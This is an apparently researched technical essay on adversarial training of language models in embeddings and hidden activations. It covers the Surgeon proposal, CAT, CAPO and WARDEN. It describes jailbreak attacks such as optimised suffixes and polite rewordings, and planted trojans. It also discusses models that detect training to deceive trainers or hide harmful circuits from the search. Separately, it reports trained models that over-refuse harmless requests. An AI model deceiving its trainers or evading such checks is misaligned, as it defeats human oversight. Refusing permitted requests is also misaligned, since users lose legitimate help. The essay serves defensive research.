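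Jermyn avoids the prediction by letting the adversary, which the post calls the Surgeon, change the model's internal state. The model processes an input $x$ and produces a latent state $s$, here the activations of all its neurons. The Surgeon has access to the input, the state and the output, and searches for a change $\delta s$ that makes the model do badly. The trainer then holds $\delta s$ fixed and adjusts the model's parameters so that it behaves well at $s + \delta s$. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon doesn't need the factors. Some value in the network must record whether they have appeared, and the Surgeon only has to find that value and change it. Jermyn compares these edits to intrusive thoughts, which a well-trained model should learn not to act on.

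### The argument in four premises

Split a network at some layer. The lower part $F$ turns a prompt $x$ into a latent state $F(x)$, and the upper part turns that state into an output. Let $h(s)$ be the harm score of the output from state $s$, and let $S$ be the set of states the adversary may choose. If $S$ contains the state of every prompt, then

$$\max_{x} h(F(x)) \;\le\; \max_{s \in S} h(s)$$

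A model that is safe throughout $S$ is then safe on every prompt, including those nobody can write. To reach that conclusion by adversarial training, developers need four things to be true:

1. $S$ contains the state that each harmful prompt produces.
2. Failures are easier to find in $S$ than among prompts.
3. A model can be safe on all of $S$ and remain useful.
4. The search finds the worst state in $S$.

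Jermyn's post is mainly about how easy the search is and how tightly to restrict the Surgeon. It doesn't address whether the restricted set still contains the states that harmful prompts produce. A verifier's sound abstraction would contain them by construction, but the sets developers use in adversarial training aren't guaranteed to.

### Which prompts a training ball contains

In practice $S$ is usually a collection of balls of radius ε, each centred on the state of one training prompt. Computing a prompt's state and measuring its distance from a ball's centre shows whether the ball contains that prompt.

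Each prompt corresponds to a single point in embedding space. These points are the reachable states, the ones that some real text produces. There are only finitely many of them for any given prompt length, so almost every point in a ball in that space is unreachable.

A ball around an $n$-token prompt contains only sequences of $n$ vectors. The same prompt with a 20-token suffix has $n + 20$ vectors, so it lies outside the ball however large ε is. The ball around a request therefore never contains that request with a GCG-optimised suffix added. An adversary could add 20 vectors and perturb those, but the ball would then contain only suffixes whose token embeddings all lie within ε of the starting vectors.

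Replacing one token with another keeps the length the same, so distance decides the matter. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, both of length 1. The distance between them is

$$\sqrt{(1 - 0.8)^2 + (0 - 0.6)^2} = \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$$

With ε = 0.05, the ball around the first token stops far short of the second. The distance between two unit vectors at angle θ is $\sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}$. These two tokens have a cosine of 0.8, but to lie within 0.05 of each other they would need a cosine of at least 0.99875, or an angle of less than three degrees. If ε limits the change to the whole sequence instead of each token, four substitutions of this size would need a radius of about 1.26.

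The same test works on a real model by comparing ε with the distance from each token in the prompt to its nearest neighbour in the embedding table. If ε is smaller than all of these distances, the only real prompt in the ball is the training prompt at its centre. Anyone with the model's weights can check this, since a 32,000-token vocabulary has only about 512 million pairs of tokens.

Embedding-space adversarial training with a small radius searches a region, but that region may contain only one real prompt, the one being perturbed. If so, any protection against other prompts has to come from generalisation, because the model never trains on them.

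Adding a suffix does not change the hidden activations of the request's tokens at any layer, because no activation depends on later positions. If the adversary may perturb only the request's positions, the suffix has no effect there to reproduce. The suffix acts through its own positions and those that follow, including the response. Text placed before the request does change the request's activations, so an adversary could reproduce that part of its effect. But the response also depends on the positions of the added text, which the ball of allowed perturbations does not include.

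| Change to a training request | Ball around its embeddings | Ball around its activations at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| One token replaced by another | Contains it if ε is at least the distance between the two embeddings | Contains it if the changes at that position and all later ones fit within ε |
| Text added after the request | Never contains it | Never contains it, and the request's own activations stay the same |
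| Text added before the request | Never contains it | Never contains it, but the request's own activations change |
| Request reworded or translated | Contains it only if the token count matches and all changes fit within ε | Same condition, with distances between activations |

There is still reason to expect more from hidden activations. Casper and colleagues argue that a model builds increasingly compressed and abstract representations as it processes an input. Two prompts with different words but the same meaning might therefore produce nearby activations, and one ball could contain many rewordings of the same length. This probably helps most with rewordings that the model already refuses. If two prompts produced identical activations at every position, the model would respond to both the same way. A jailbreak that succeeds where the plain request fails must therefore change the activations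 somewhere, and whether that change fits within ε again has to be measured.

An edit might also have the same effect on the output as a suffix without reproducing the suffix's activations. Training against the edit could then make the suffix less effective too. This is plausible, but the inequality above doesn't support it, because the inequality requires the suffix's own state to be in $S$.

### Whether failures are easier to find inside the model

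Jermyn thinks the Surgeon's job is so much easier than an ordinary adversary's that the main difficulty is restraining the Surgeon. Zeyu Qin wrote in a comment on the post that selectively modifying the inner state is no easier than searching for adversarial inputs, but gave no reason.

Another comment on *Latent Adversarial Training* gives one. Suppose a single neuron's value is normally near 0 but becomes very large when the factors of RSA-2048 have appeared. If the Surgeon may change each activation by only a small amount, it cannot directly make this value large. It would have to make small changes to the many neurons that feed into this one, and the only combination that works might encode the factors. Finding that combination could then be as hard as factoring the number, so searching inside the model would not help.

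The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the Surgeon's changes, so that it could make a few large ones or many small ones. Jermyn liked the idea, and also proposed basing the limit on the model's weights. If inputs and weights are all about 1 and each of $d$ layers has $N$ neurons, activations cannot grow much beyond $N^d$. For 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, that is about $4 \times 10^{115}$. A limit this loose would satisfy the first premise, because it would include every state that a prompt could produce, but no useful model could be safe at every state within it. Jermyn also mentioned a tighter limit, based on how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector.

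Experiments leave little doubt that an adversary with generous limits has great power. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much text an adversary can dictate by changing the vectors of a few tokens. Fort gave small language models random tokens as context, chose a random sequence of target tokens, and used gradients to find a change to the first $a$ vectors that would make the model output the target exactly. The longest target that the adversary could control, with success defined at a 50% threshold, grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

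$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one perturbed vector controls. Fort also expressed the result in bits. A vector has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so the number of input bits spent per output bit is

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

For the smallest Pythia model, $d = 512$, $p = 16$, $V = 50{,}304$ and $\kappa = 24.2$, which gives 8,192 input bits for about 378 output bits, or a ratio of 21.7. Five of Fort's eight models gave these results:

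| Model | Numbers per vector | Output tokens controlled per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort describes the ratio as remarkably stable, at roughly 16 to 25. This fits the Pythia family, but Phi-1 needed twice as many bits as the top of that range. Longer vectors generally gave the adversary more control, although the largest Pythia model was easier to defend than the next largest by this measure.

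On the smallest Pythia model, Fort also searched for real tokens that would force a chosen output. It took about eight input tokens to control one output token, whereas one perturbed vector controlled about 24, roughly 200 times as many as one input token. The token search was greedy, fixing one token at a time, so a better search might have needed fewer than eight. Per bit, however, tokens controlled the output more efficiently, at 8.3 input bits per output bit. Fort suggests this is because the model trained on tokens and never saw arbitrary vectors.

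The adversary's advantage therefore comes largely from having far more values to choose from. This supports the claim that failures are easier to find among vectors, but prompts can produce almost none of the extra values, so an adversary may find a failure easily and still learn little about any prompt. Fort's main experiments also don't show what an adversary could do within a small radius, because they limit how many numbers it can change but don't require each change to be small. In one example, the adversary made a model complete a sum with the word "turtle" by changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in one token's vector, one of them by more than 8.

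Casper and colleagues cite an earlier version of the work, Fort (2023), as evidence of sensitivity deeper in the network. Fort tried some perturbations at later layers but ran all the detailed experiments on vectors directly after the embedding layer. Those experiments are good evidence about embeddings but weaker evidence about the middle of a network.

### Whether a model can be safe on every permitted state

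If perturbing one vector can force a model to produce a hundred chosen tokens, it can easily force the short agreeable opening that usually leads to a harmful response. No ordinary model is safe against an adversary who can do this. Fort expects adversarial training to change the ratio of input bits to output bits, but did not test any adversarially trained models.

Some sets of states are impossible to defend even with training. Jermyn's example is a model that must never output a particular word. A Surgeon who edits the last layer can push the activation straight towards that word. Leaving aside the rescaling that many models apply at this point, the final step multiplies the last activation $v$ by a weight vector for each token. If $w_r$ belongs to the token that opens a refusal and $w_c$ to the one that opens a compliant answer, the model prefers refusal by

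$$m = (w_r - w_c) \cdot v$$

An edit of length ε in the worst direction lowers this margin by $\varepsilon \lVert w_r - w_c \rVert$. The model still refuses only if the margin was larger than that, and no later layer can correct the damage. Jermyn would therefore bar the Surgeon from the last few layers. Jermyn also suggests letting it change at most about 10% of the activations in a layer and limiting the size of each change.

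Earlier layers have a different problem, because states near a harmful request can belong to harmless requests that the model should answer. Suppose a harmful request has the state $(1, 0)$, a harmless one has $(0.8, 0.6)$, and a rewording of the harmful request has $(0.6, 0.8)$. The harmless request is 0.63 away from the harmful one and the rewording is 0.89 away, so any ball around the harmful request that contains the rewording also contains the harmless request. Training on that ball would push the model to both refuse and answer at the same point. The developer therefore has to choose between a radius that misses the rewording and a model that refuses too much.

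Perturbing a layer that arranges prompts mostly by how harmful they are, and little by their wording, would reduce this conflict. That is a better reason to perturb hidden activations than the ease of the search, but it depends on how a particular model represents harmful requests at a particular layer.

Casper and colleagues regard the extra states as an advantage. They point out that the mappings between layers are not typically surjective, so some latent states correspond to no real input. They think these states might allow latent adversarial training (LAT), which is their and Jermyn's name for training under perturbed activations, to make up for failures that developers never identified. An adversary confined to the states of known prompts could find only failures on those prompts.

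They still try to limit how far the adversary can move the activations. After each attack, they clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed values in the current batch. This reduces the risk of training on irrelevant states, but the range only roughly matches what text can produce. Suppose two neurons always have equal values between 0 and 1 on the prompts in a batch. Clipping permits the pair (0, 1), which may never occur on any text. It would also exclude the pair (1.2, 1.2), even if an unseen jailbreak produced it.

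Jermyn expects developers to find workable limits by experiment. They could start with tight limits on small models and loosen them as the model becomes more robust. In the discussion of the post, Jermyn said the central question is whether a Surgeon can be strong enough to be useful while a well-behaved model can still beat it. If the Surgeon always wins, the limits are too loose, and developers would easily notice. If the limits are so tight that they exclude the states of real jailbreaks, the problem is harder to notice because the model still does well in training.

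### When the Surgeon stops finding failures

A gradient search through activations, like any gradient search, can miss the worst state. Training against the search adds another risk, because the model might keep the harmful behaviour in a form the search cannot find instead of losing it.

Jozdien, another commenter, asked whether LAT would encourage a model to encrypt its internal workings. Stephen Casper, the paper's first author, replied that it generally wouldn't. To do this actively, a model would have to know and control its own activations, which Casper considers possible but very difficult.

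Jozdien's worry applies even if the model doesn't plan anything. In a follow-up comment on *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jozdien suggested that "encrypted" might mean only that the Surgeon was too weak to identify the circuit, and that training might move the model away from easily identifiable circuits instead of away from deception. Jermyn agreed that this could happen. Gradient descent lowers the loss under the attacks used in training, so it has no tendency to remove a circuit that those attacks miss.

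A stronger Surgeon would miss fewer failures, and one commenter proposed training it in step with the model or giving it more computing time. Jermyn thought both were good ideas, but also wants the Surgeon to be much simpler than the model, closer to a program that tries many variations than to a second neural network, so that developers can be sure it has no harmful aims of its own. Making the Surgeon stronger conflicts with keeping it simple if failures in larger models are hidden in more complicated ways.

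Jermyn's answer is to begin early. A model that is just starting to deceive its trainers probably has a simple circuit that detects training and switches between good and bad behaviour. The Surgeon could find that circuit and expose the bad behaviour before the circuit becomes harder to find. Jermyn thinks the method cannot make a model safe once robust deception has developed. On this view, developers who apply LAT only to a finished chat model have missed the best time to use it against deception.

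### What the latent adversary stands for

Casper and colleagues perturb a model's activations during training to protect it from problems that developers cannot specify in advance, such as new kinds of jailbreak and trojans. A trojan is a harmful behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that a particular trigger sets off. The perturbation stands in for the unknown trigger, and if it activates the same internal mechanism as the trigger would, training can suppress that mechanism. Casper and colleagues say explicitly that they are not defending against an attacker who can edit activations, which most chatbot users cannot do.

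This claim is weaker than the first premise, and it can hold even though the containment test fails. A ball can omit the jailbreak's state if it contains another state in which the same mechanism operates, and if suppressing the mechanism there also suppresses it under the jailbreak. Whether suppression carries over depends on how training generalises, so only experiments can settle this. A low success rate for attacks on activations is not evidence that suppression carries over. The relevant test is whether the model resists prompts and triggers that were not used in its training.

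Casper and colleagues tested their models on trojans and on kinds of attack left out of training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) usually did better than training on perturbed inputs or embeddings, but in some configurations both methods made a language model more susceptible to a trojan the researchers had planted. Evidently, suppressing a mechanism near the training prompts doesn't always suppress it when the real trigger appears.

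In some systems, attackers really can influence activations. Fort points to models that insert encoded images among the vectors of the text, and to retrieval systems that add encoded documents in the same way. Whoever supplies the image or controls the documents can produce some internal states that no typed prompt could, so robustness to perturbed vectors is useful in its own right on these systems.

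## Training on perturbed token embeddings

Researchers perturbed token embeddings during training to make models more accurate, years before anyone used the method against jailbreaks. At the time, people usually built text classifiers by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on a limited set of labelled sentences, which it easily overfitted. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalised the classifier for changing its output when an adversary moved a sentence's embeddings by up to $10^{-5}$. Combined with a limit on how far each training step could move the model, this raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) trained on the perturbed embeddings themselves and raised BERT's score on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. The paper explicitly sets security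 aside, but it also calls its adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no choice of words can. That would follow only if the allowed perturbations also included the text adversary's edits, but *FreeLB* keeps perturbations small to preserve the sentence's meaning.

Xhonneux and colleagues applied the idea to defend against jailbreaks. They fine-tuned chat models of 2 to 7 billion parameters with continuous adversarial training (CAT) and continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO). Both methods search a small ball around the embeddings of each harmful request for a point where the model is likely to comply, then train the model to refuse there. The two methods differ in how they keep the model useful.

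### The ball and the search inside it

Each adversarial training example has three parts: a harmful request $x$, a harmful opening $\hat{y}$ that complies with it, and a refusal $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." If the request has $n$ tokens with embeddings $E(v_1), \dots, E(v_n)$, the adversary may replace them with

$$E(v_1) + \delta_1,\; \dots,\; E(v_n) + \delta_n \qquad \text{where } \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

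The limit applies to each token separately, so a longer request gives the adversary more room in total.

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. They give 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for the two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. The paper's appendix lists 0.3 for the CAT versions of those two, so it is unclear which radius was used. If all embeddings had the average length, a ball of radius 0.1 would contain a second token only if the angle between the two embeddings was less than 6 degrees, or about 17 degrees for a radius of 0.3. Few pairs of tokens are likely to be that close, so most of these balls probably contain only one real prompt, the training request.

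Ordinary adversarial training looks for any input that makes the correct answer unlikely. CAT and CAPO look for one that makes a particular harmful opening likely, because a model that responds with nonsense has not done what a jailbreak is for. The search takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x + \delta^{t})\big)$$

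and keeps the result inside the ball. The sign function discards the size of each number in the gradient, so every coordinate moves by the same amount α in whichever direction makes the harmful opening more likely.

### One update worked by hand

Suppose the model can give only two responses, the harmful opening with probability $p$ and the refusal with probability $1 - p$. The harmful log-odds are $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the two are equally likely. Suppose also that the request has three tokens and that $z$ is linear in their embeddings:

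$$z(\delta) = -0.5 + g_1 \cdot \delta_1 + g_2 \cdot \delta_2 + g_3 \cdot \delta_3, \qquad \lVert g_i \rVert = 4$$

Without a perturbation, the log-odds of compliance are −0.5, so the model complies with probability 0.38. With ε = 0.05, the adversary can move each token's embedding by at most a twentieth of the average length. Moving one embedding that far directly along $g_i$ gives the largest possible increase in the log-odds, $4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$. Doing this for all three tokens raises the log-odds by 0.6, to 0.1, and the model becomes more likely to comply than not, with probability 0.52.

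The trainer can lower the log-odds at the centre of the ball to below −0.6, which makes the model less likely to answer this request. Alternatively, it can reduce the gradient norms from 4 to below 3.33, which makes the model less sensitive to changes in the embeddings. Either change lowers the loss, which does not distinguish between them.

In this linear example, making the worst point safe makes the whole ball safe, so the trainer would have proved the ball safe. A real network is nonlinear inside the ball, so the trainer would only have searched the ball without proving it safe.

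The search can miss the worst point even in the linear case, because it moves every coordinate by the same amount and so doesn't follow the gradient exactly. If each gradient's entries look like draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, a search that starts at the centre achieves about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 80%, of the possible gain. The log-odds of complying then rise by 0.48 instead of 0.6, to −0.02, which leaves the probability just under one half. A tester who counted a failure only when compliance was the more likely response would pass a ball that contains a failure. The shortfall matters less in training, because the loss penalises any probability of complying.

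### CAT's three losses

After the search, CAT updates the model on a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

CAT adapts this three-part loss from R2D2, the earlier method that trains on optimised suffixes, and evaluates the toward and away losses at the perturbed embeddings. The harmless conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ come from UltraChat200k, a public dataset, and training uses seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

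The toward and away losses use the same perturbation, the one that promotes the harmful opening. Another point in the ball may make the refusal less likely without making that opening more likely, but CAT doesn't search for such points. Xhonneux and colleagues mention a second search for them as future work, but it would require more computation.

R2D2's away loss was instead $-\log(1-p)$. In the two-response example, its slope with respect to the log-odds is $p$, while the slope of CAT's $\log p$ is $1 - p$. When the harmful opening has a probability of 1%, the slope is 0.01 for R2D2's loss and 0.99 for CAT's. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's loss and could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

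The stronger push has a cost. Since $\log p$ has no lower limit, training can go on reducing it forever, and in early experiments the away loss came to dominate. Models that took it too far stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore weakens each adversarial loss once it falls below a cut-off $c$:

$$L = \begin{cases} L' & \text{if } L' \ge c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,L' & \text{if } L' < c \end{cases}$$

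Below the cut-off the gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size, so the example almost stops influencing the model. The usual cut-offs are −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss. For a single token, these correspond to a probability of 0.7% for the harmful one and 61% for the refusal. (The paper prints the inequalities the other way round, which would weaken training on exactly those examples that the model still gets wrong. Its appendix describes clamping low values, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

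The cut-offs may not be necessary. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) removed them and found that robustness improved. It also replaced the utility loss with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on harmless text. Two of the CAT researchers worked on this revision.

### CAPO's preference loss

CAPO replaces all three losses with one, which it adapts from preference training, where a model learns to favour one response over another. It compares the model in training, $f_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the original, $f_{\theta_0}$:

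$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad L = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The quantity $h$ measures how much more strongly the model prefers the refusal under attack than the frozen copy of the original model does on the unperturbed request. The frozen copy always receives the unperturbed request because perturbing its input as well made training unstable.

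For Gemma, β is 0.25, so the target for $h$ is 2. In the worked example, the original model's log-odds of refusing were 0.5, and the attack reduced them to −0.1. At the start of training, $h$ is therefore −0.6 and the loss is $(-0.6 - 2)^2 = 6.76$. The loss reaches zero when the log-odds of refusing under attack are 2.5, which means the model complies with a probability of about 8%. Raising the log-odds further increases the loss again, so CAPO doesn't need cut-offs.

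CAPO also uses no utility data. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that its loss implicitly keeps the model close to the original and so prevents it from refusing everything. But CAPO computes this loss only on harmful requests, and a model could satisfy it on all of them while changing its answers to harmless requests. Whether this happens needs to be tested.

### What the search costs and what it contributes

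Both algorithms make most text attacks on most of the tested models less successful, at a small fraction of R2D2's cost. Xhonneux and colleagues counted every forward and backward pass through the network:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to make one adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

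The paper's headline figure of 299 times less compute than R2D2 is for CAPO. By the same totals, CAT uses about 708 times less. Counting passes somewhat overstates the continuous methods' advantage, because half of their passes are backward passes, which typically take about twice as long as forward passes. Counting each backward pass as two lowers CAPO's advantage to about 200 times. That is still a large enough difference to let researchers with a few graphics cards run adversarial training on a seven-billion-parameter model.

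Using less compute per example allows training on more examples, but the number is still limited. CAPO uses 23,040 perturbed prompts (360 updates with 64 harmful requests each), and CAT uses 6,240 (780 updates with eight each). Each perturbed prompt is the end point of one short search in a space with thousands of dimensions per token.

Fine-tuning on refusals does little to make the models more robust unless the requests are perturbed. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this by training Gemma with CAPO's loss on unperturbed requests. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 67.5%, a difference of one request out of the 40 in the test. With perturbations, CAPO brought it down to 17.5%. On Phi-3-mini, training without perturbations raised GCG's success rate by 2.5 points.

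It's less clear that the search has to be a good one. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a single step as long as the radius of the ball. GCG's success rate on Gemma fell by 62.5 percentage points, slightly more than with ten steps, though benchmark scores also fell somewhat more. If robustness came from finding the worst point in each ball, one crude step should have done worse. With 40 requests and one model, this is only weak evidence that training in roughly the right direction matters more than reaching the maximum. Training on random perturbations of the same size would be a useful further control, since it would separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of adding noise.

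### A larger ball costs usefulness

In the worked example, doubling ε to 0.1 doubles the adversary's gain to 1.2. To keep the whole ball safe without flattening the gradients, the trainer would then have to reduce the probability of complying with the plain request to 23% instead of 35%. A larger radius sets a stricter requirement at every training request, and some of the resulting caution is likely to affect harmless requests too.

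Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying ε and β. They measured robustness by GCG's final loss, a proxy that is high when the attack fails, and usefulness by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The version that resisted GCG best, with a loss of about 15, scored zero on MMLU. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so this model was presumably no longer answering. Other versions scored about 39%, the same as the original model, but had almost no resistance to GCG. The main text associates larger radii with more robustness and less usefulness, as the worked example would suggest, but the appendix describes the same plot with the direction reversed. The trade-off is clear either way, but seven models are too few to show how steep it is.

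Protection also weakens outside the ball. Within the training radius, the attack used by Xhonneux and colleagues made less progress on models trained with CAT and CAPO than on the originals. When they removed the limit on the perturbation, the same attack drove the loss to zero on every model they tried, including the trained ones. They ran this test to confirm that training had not merely made the gradients useless to an attacker, which would have stalled the search.

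Hu and colleagues dropped the radius and controlled the adversary's strength only through the number of steps. This leaves one fewer setting to tune, but the searched region no longer has a preset boundary. It extends as far as the optimiser can move in the allowed steps, which depends on the gradients along its path.

### Refusing harmless requests that sound like the training data

The R2D2 model refused most of 40 harmless requests that were phrased as short commands, as the harmful requests in HarmBench are. Xhonneux and colleagues gave the same 40 commands to their own models. They also reworded harmful requests as polite questions and sent them without any attack.

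| Model | Harmless commands answered | Polite harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 100% | 52.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with CAT | 97.5% | 0% |
| R2D2 model | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 97.5% | 25% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAT | 65% | 10% |
| Phi-3-mini with CAPO | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B, original | 100% | 5% |
| Gemma-2B with CAT | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B with CAPO | 100% | 10% |

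Training on embeddings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Phi-3-mini with CAT refused about a third of the harmless commands, and Mistral-7B with CAPO refused about 36%. Gemma with CAPO complied with four polite harmful requests, compared with two for the original model. The difference is too small to show that training made Gemma worse, but politeness alone still worked on some requests. A polite rewording usually changes the number of tokens, so it lies outside the ball around the original command. The success rates in the right-hand column may be too low, because Xhonneux and colleagues found several harmful answers that the automatic judge had marked as safe.

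This kind of damage tends not to show up on standard benchmarks. Developers normally run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that a chat program puts around each user message, and a model that refuses constantly in a chat may answer normally without the template. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions and Zephyr with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with their version of CAT, its MMLU score hardly changed, from 63.8% to 63.7%, but its compliance rate on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution, fell from 66.0% to 46.4%.

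*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains how such refusals arise in ordinary safety fine-tuning. A harmful training request also contains harmless material, such as "can you help me" or a mention of making a video, and the model learns to associate refusal with all of it. Xue, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After fine-tuning on harmful requests alone, it refused all the cleaned-up ones. When general harmless data made up 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71%, and the rate fell to 45% as they reworded the cleaned-up requests to be less like the originals.

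General harmless data therefore helps less than one might expect, because little of it resembles the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues instead trained on 248 harmless examples built from the cleaned-up requests. The model then refused 1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 96% after training with about 22,000 general examples. However, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. CAT's utility data is also general conversation, so adding examples built from cleaned-up requests might help there too, but Xue and colleagues did not test continuous training.

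### Giving hard examples more weight

Later methods keep the search in embedding space and change other parts of the recipe. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine it with discrete attacks, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) adds a regulariser on the embedding table. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, change how training combines the losses from different examples. CAT and CAPO average them, so a few requests on which the model still fails badly can disappear among many that it already handles. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, trains on a worst-case average instead:

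$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\; \mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) \le r} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L_\theta\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) = \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

Here $P$ gives every training example equal probability, and $Q$ is any other distribution whose divergence from $P$ is at most $r$. The set of permitted distributions is called a divergence ball. (WARDEN also subtracts a small multiple of the divergence, for numerical stability.) The inner maximum has a simple solution, in which example $i$ with adversarial loss $L_i$ receives a weight proportional to

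$$e^{L_i/\tau}$$

A large τ gives nearly equal weights, and a small τ puts most of the weight on the hardest examples. The more successful variant of WARDEN recalculates τ at each training step from the losses in the current batch.

In a batch of four requests with losses 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 2, ordinary averaging gives each request a weight of 25%. With $r = 0.1$, the request with loss 2 can receive at most about 46%, leaving 18% for each of the others, so the model learns most from the request it handles worst.

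Suppose there is a fifth request, outside the training data, on which the loss would be 9. Its probability under $P$ is zero. If $Q$ gave it any probability, the formula would divide by zero and the divergence would be infinite. Every $Q$ in the ball must therefore give it zero probability too, however large $r$ is, so the worst case is only the worst weighting of requests already in the training data. WARDEN still finds new perturbations around those requests as the model changes, but it never adds a new request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting observed examples does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

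The earlier methods were retrained from public code, and WARDEN was then added to them. Attack success below is averaged over plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, on 40 HarmBench behaviours.

| Model and method | Attack success without WARDEN | With WARDEN | Harmless commands answered without WARDEN | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
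| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (τ recalculated) | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT (τ learned gradually) | 6.3% | 0% | 100% | 65% |

The first row is the best evidence for the method, because attack success halves and the model remains almost as willing to answer harmless commands. In two other rows, the models became more robust but also refused many more harmless commands. The attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of the harmless commands, and Zephyr answered fewer than half. Refusing more of everything also lowers attack success, so we can't tell from the success rates in those rows how much of the improvement comes from recognising harm.

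The size of the gain on Mistral also depends on the baseline. GCG succeeded on 55% of requests against Zhang and colleagues' retrained CAPO model, compared with 20% in the original CAPO experiments, but the retrained model also answered far more harmless commands. Two runs of nominally the same method struck very different balances between robustness and compliance with harmless commands, so a single figure for CAPO on Mistral is not very informative.

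Reweighting also has to be tuned. On Mistral, attack success was lowest at a divergence radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger radii, probably because a few examples then dominated each update. A variant with a fixed reweighting strength had an average attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without WARDEN.

Hu and colleagues address the prompts that reweighting cannot reach. They distinguish two errors in adversarial training: failing to find the worst point near a training prompt, and training on prompts that poorly represent the real range of harmful requests. A better search inside the ball around each prompt reduces only the first error. To reduce the second, they write 1,000 prompts for each harmful response with a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt to fit a given response. They keep the 16 that work best against the target model and run their version of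 CAT on those. Raising the number of new prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of their strongest test attack from 54% to 22%. This test favours their method because the attack writes its prompts with the same kind of diffusion model, although the harmful behaviours came from a different benchmark.

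## Training on perturbed hidden activations

CAT and CAPO perturb the vectors that enter a model's first layer, while latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden activations that come out of later layers. LAT aims to activate a harmful mechanism without finding a prompt that activates it. Experiments with planted trojans test this clearly because the researchers know which trigger they left out of the training data.

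### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Split the model at the attacked layer into a lower part $f_\theta$ and an upper part $g_\theta$. In the version that Casper and colleagues tested, the adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$ between the two parts, and training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the response the model should give. This attack is untargeted. The adversary raises the loss on the good response and doesn't care what replaces it.

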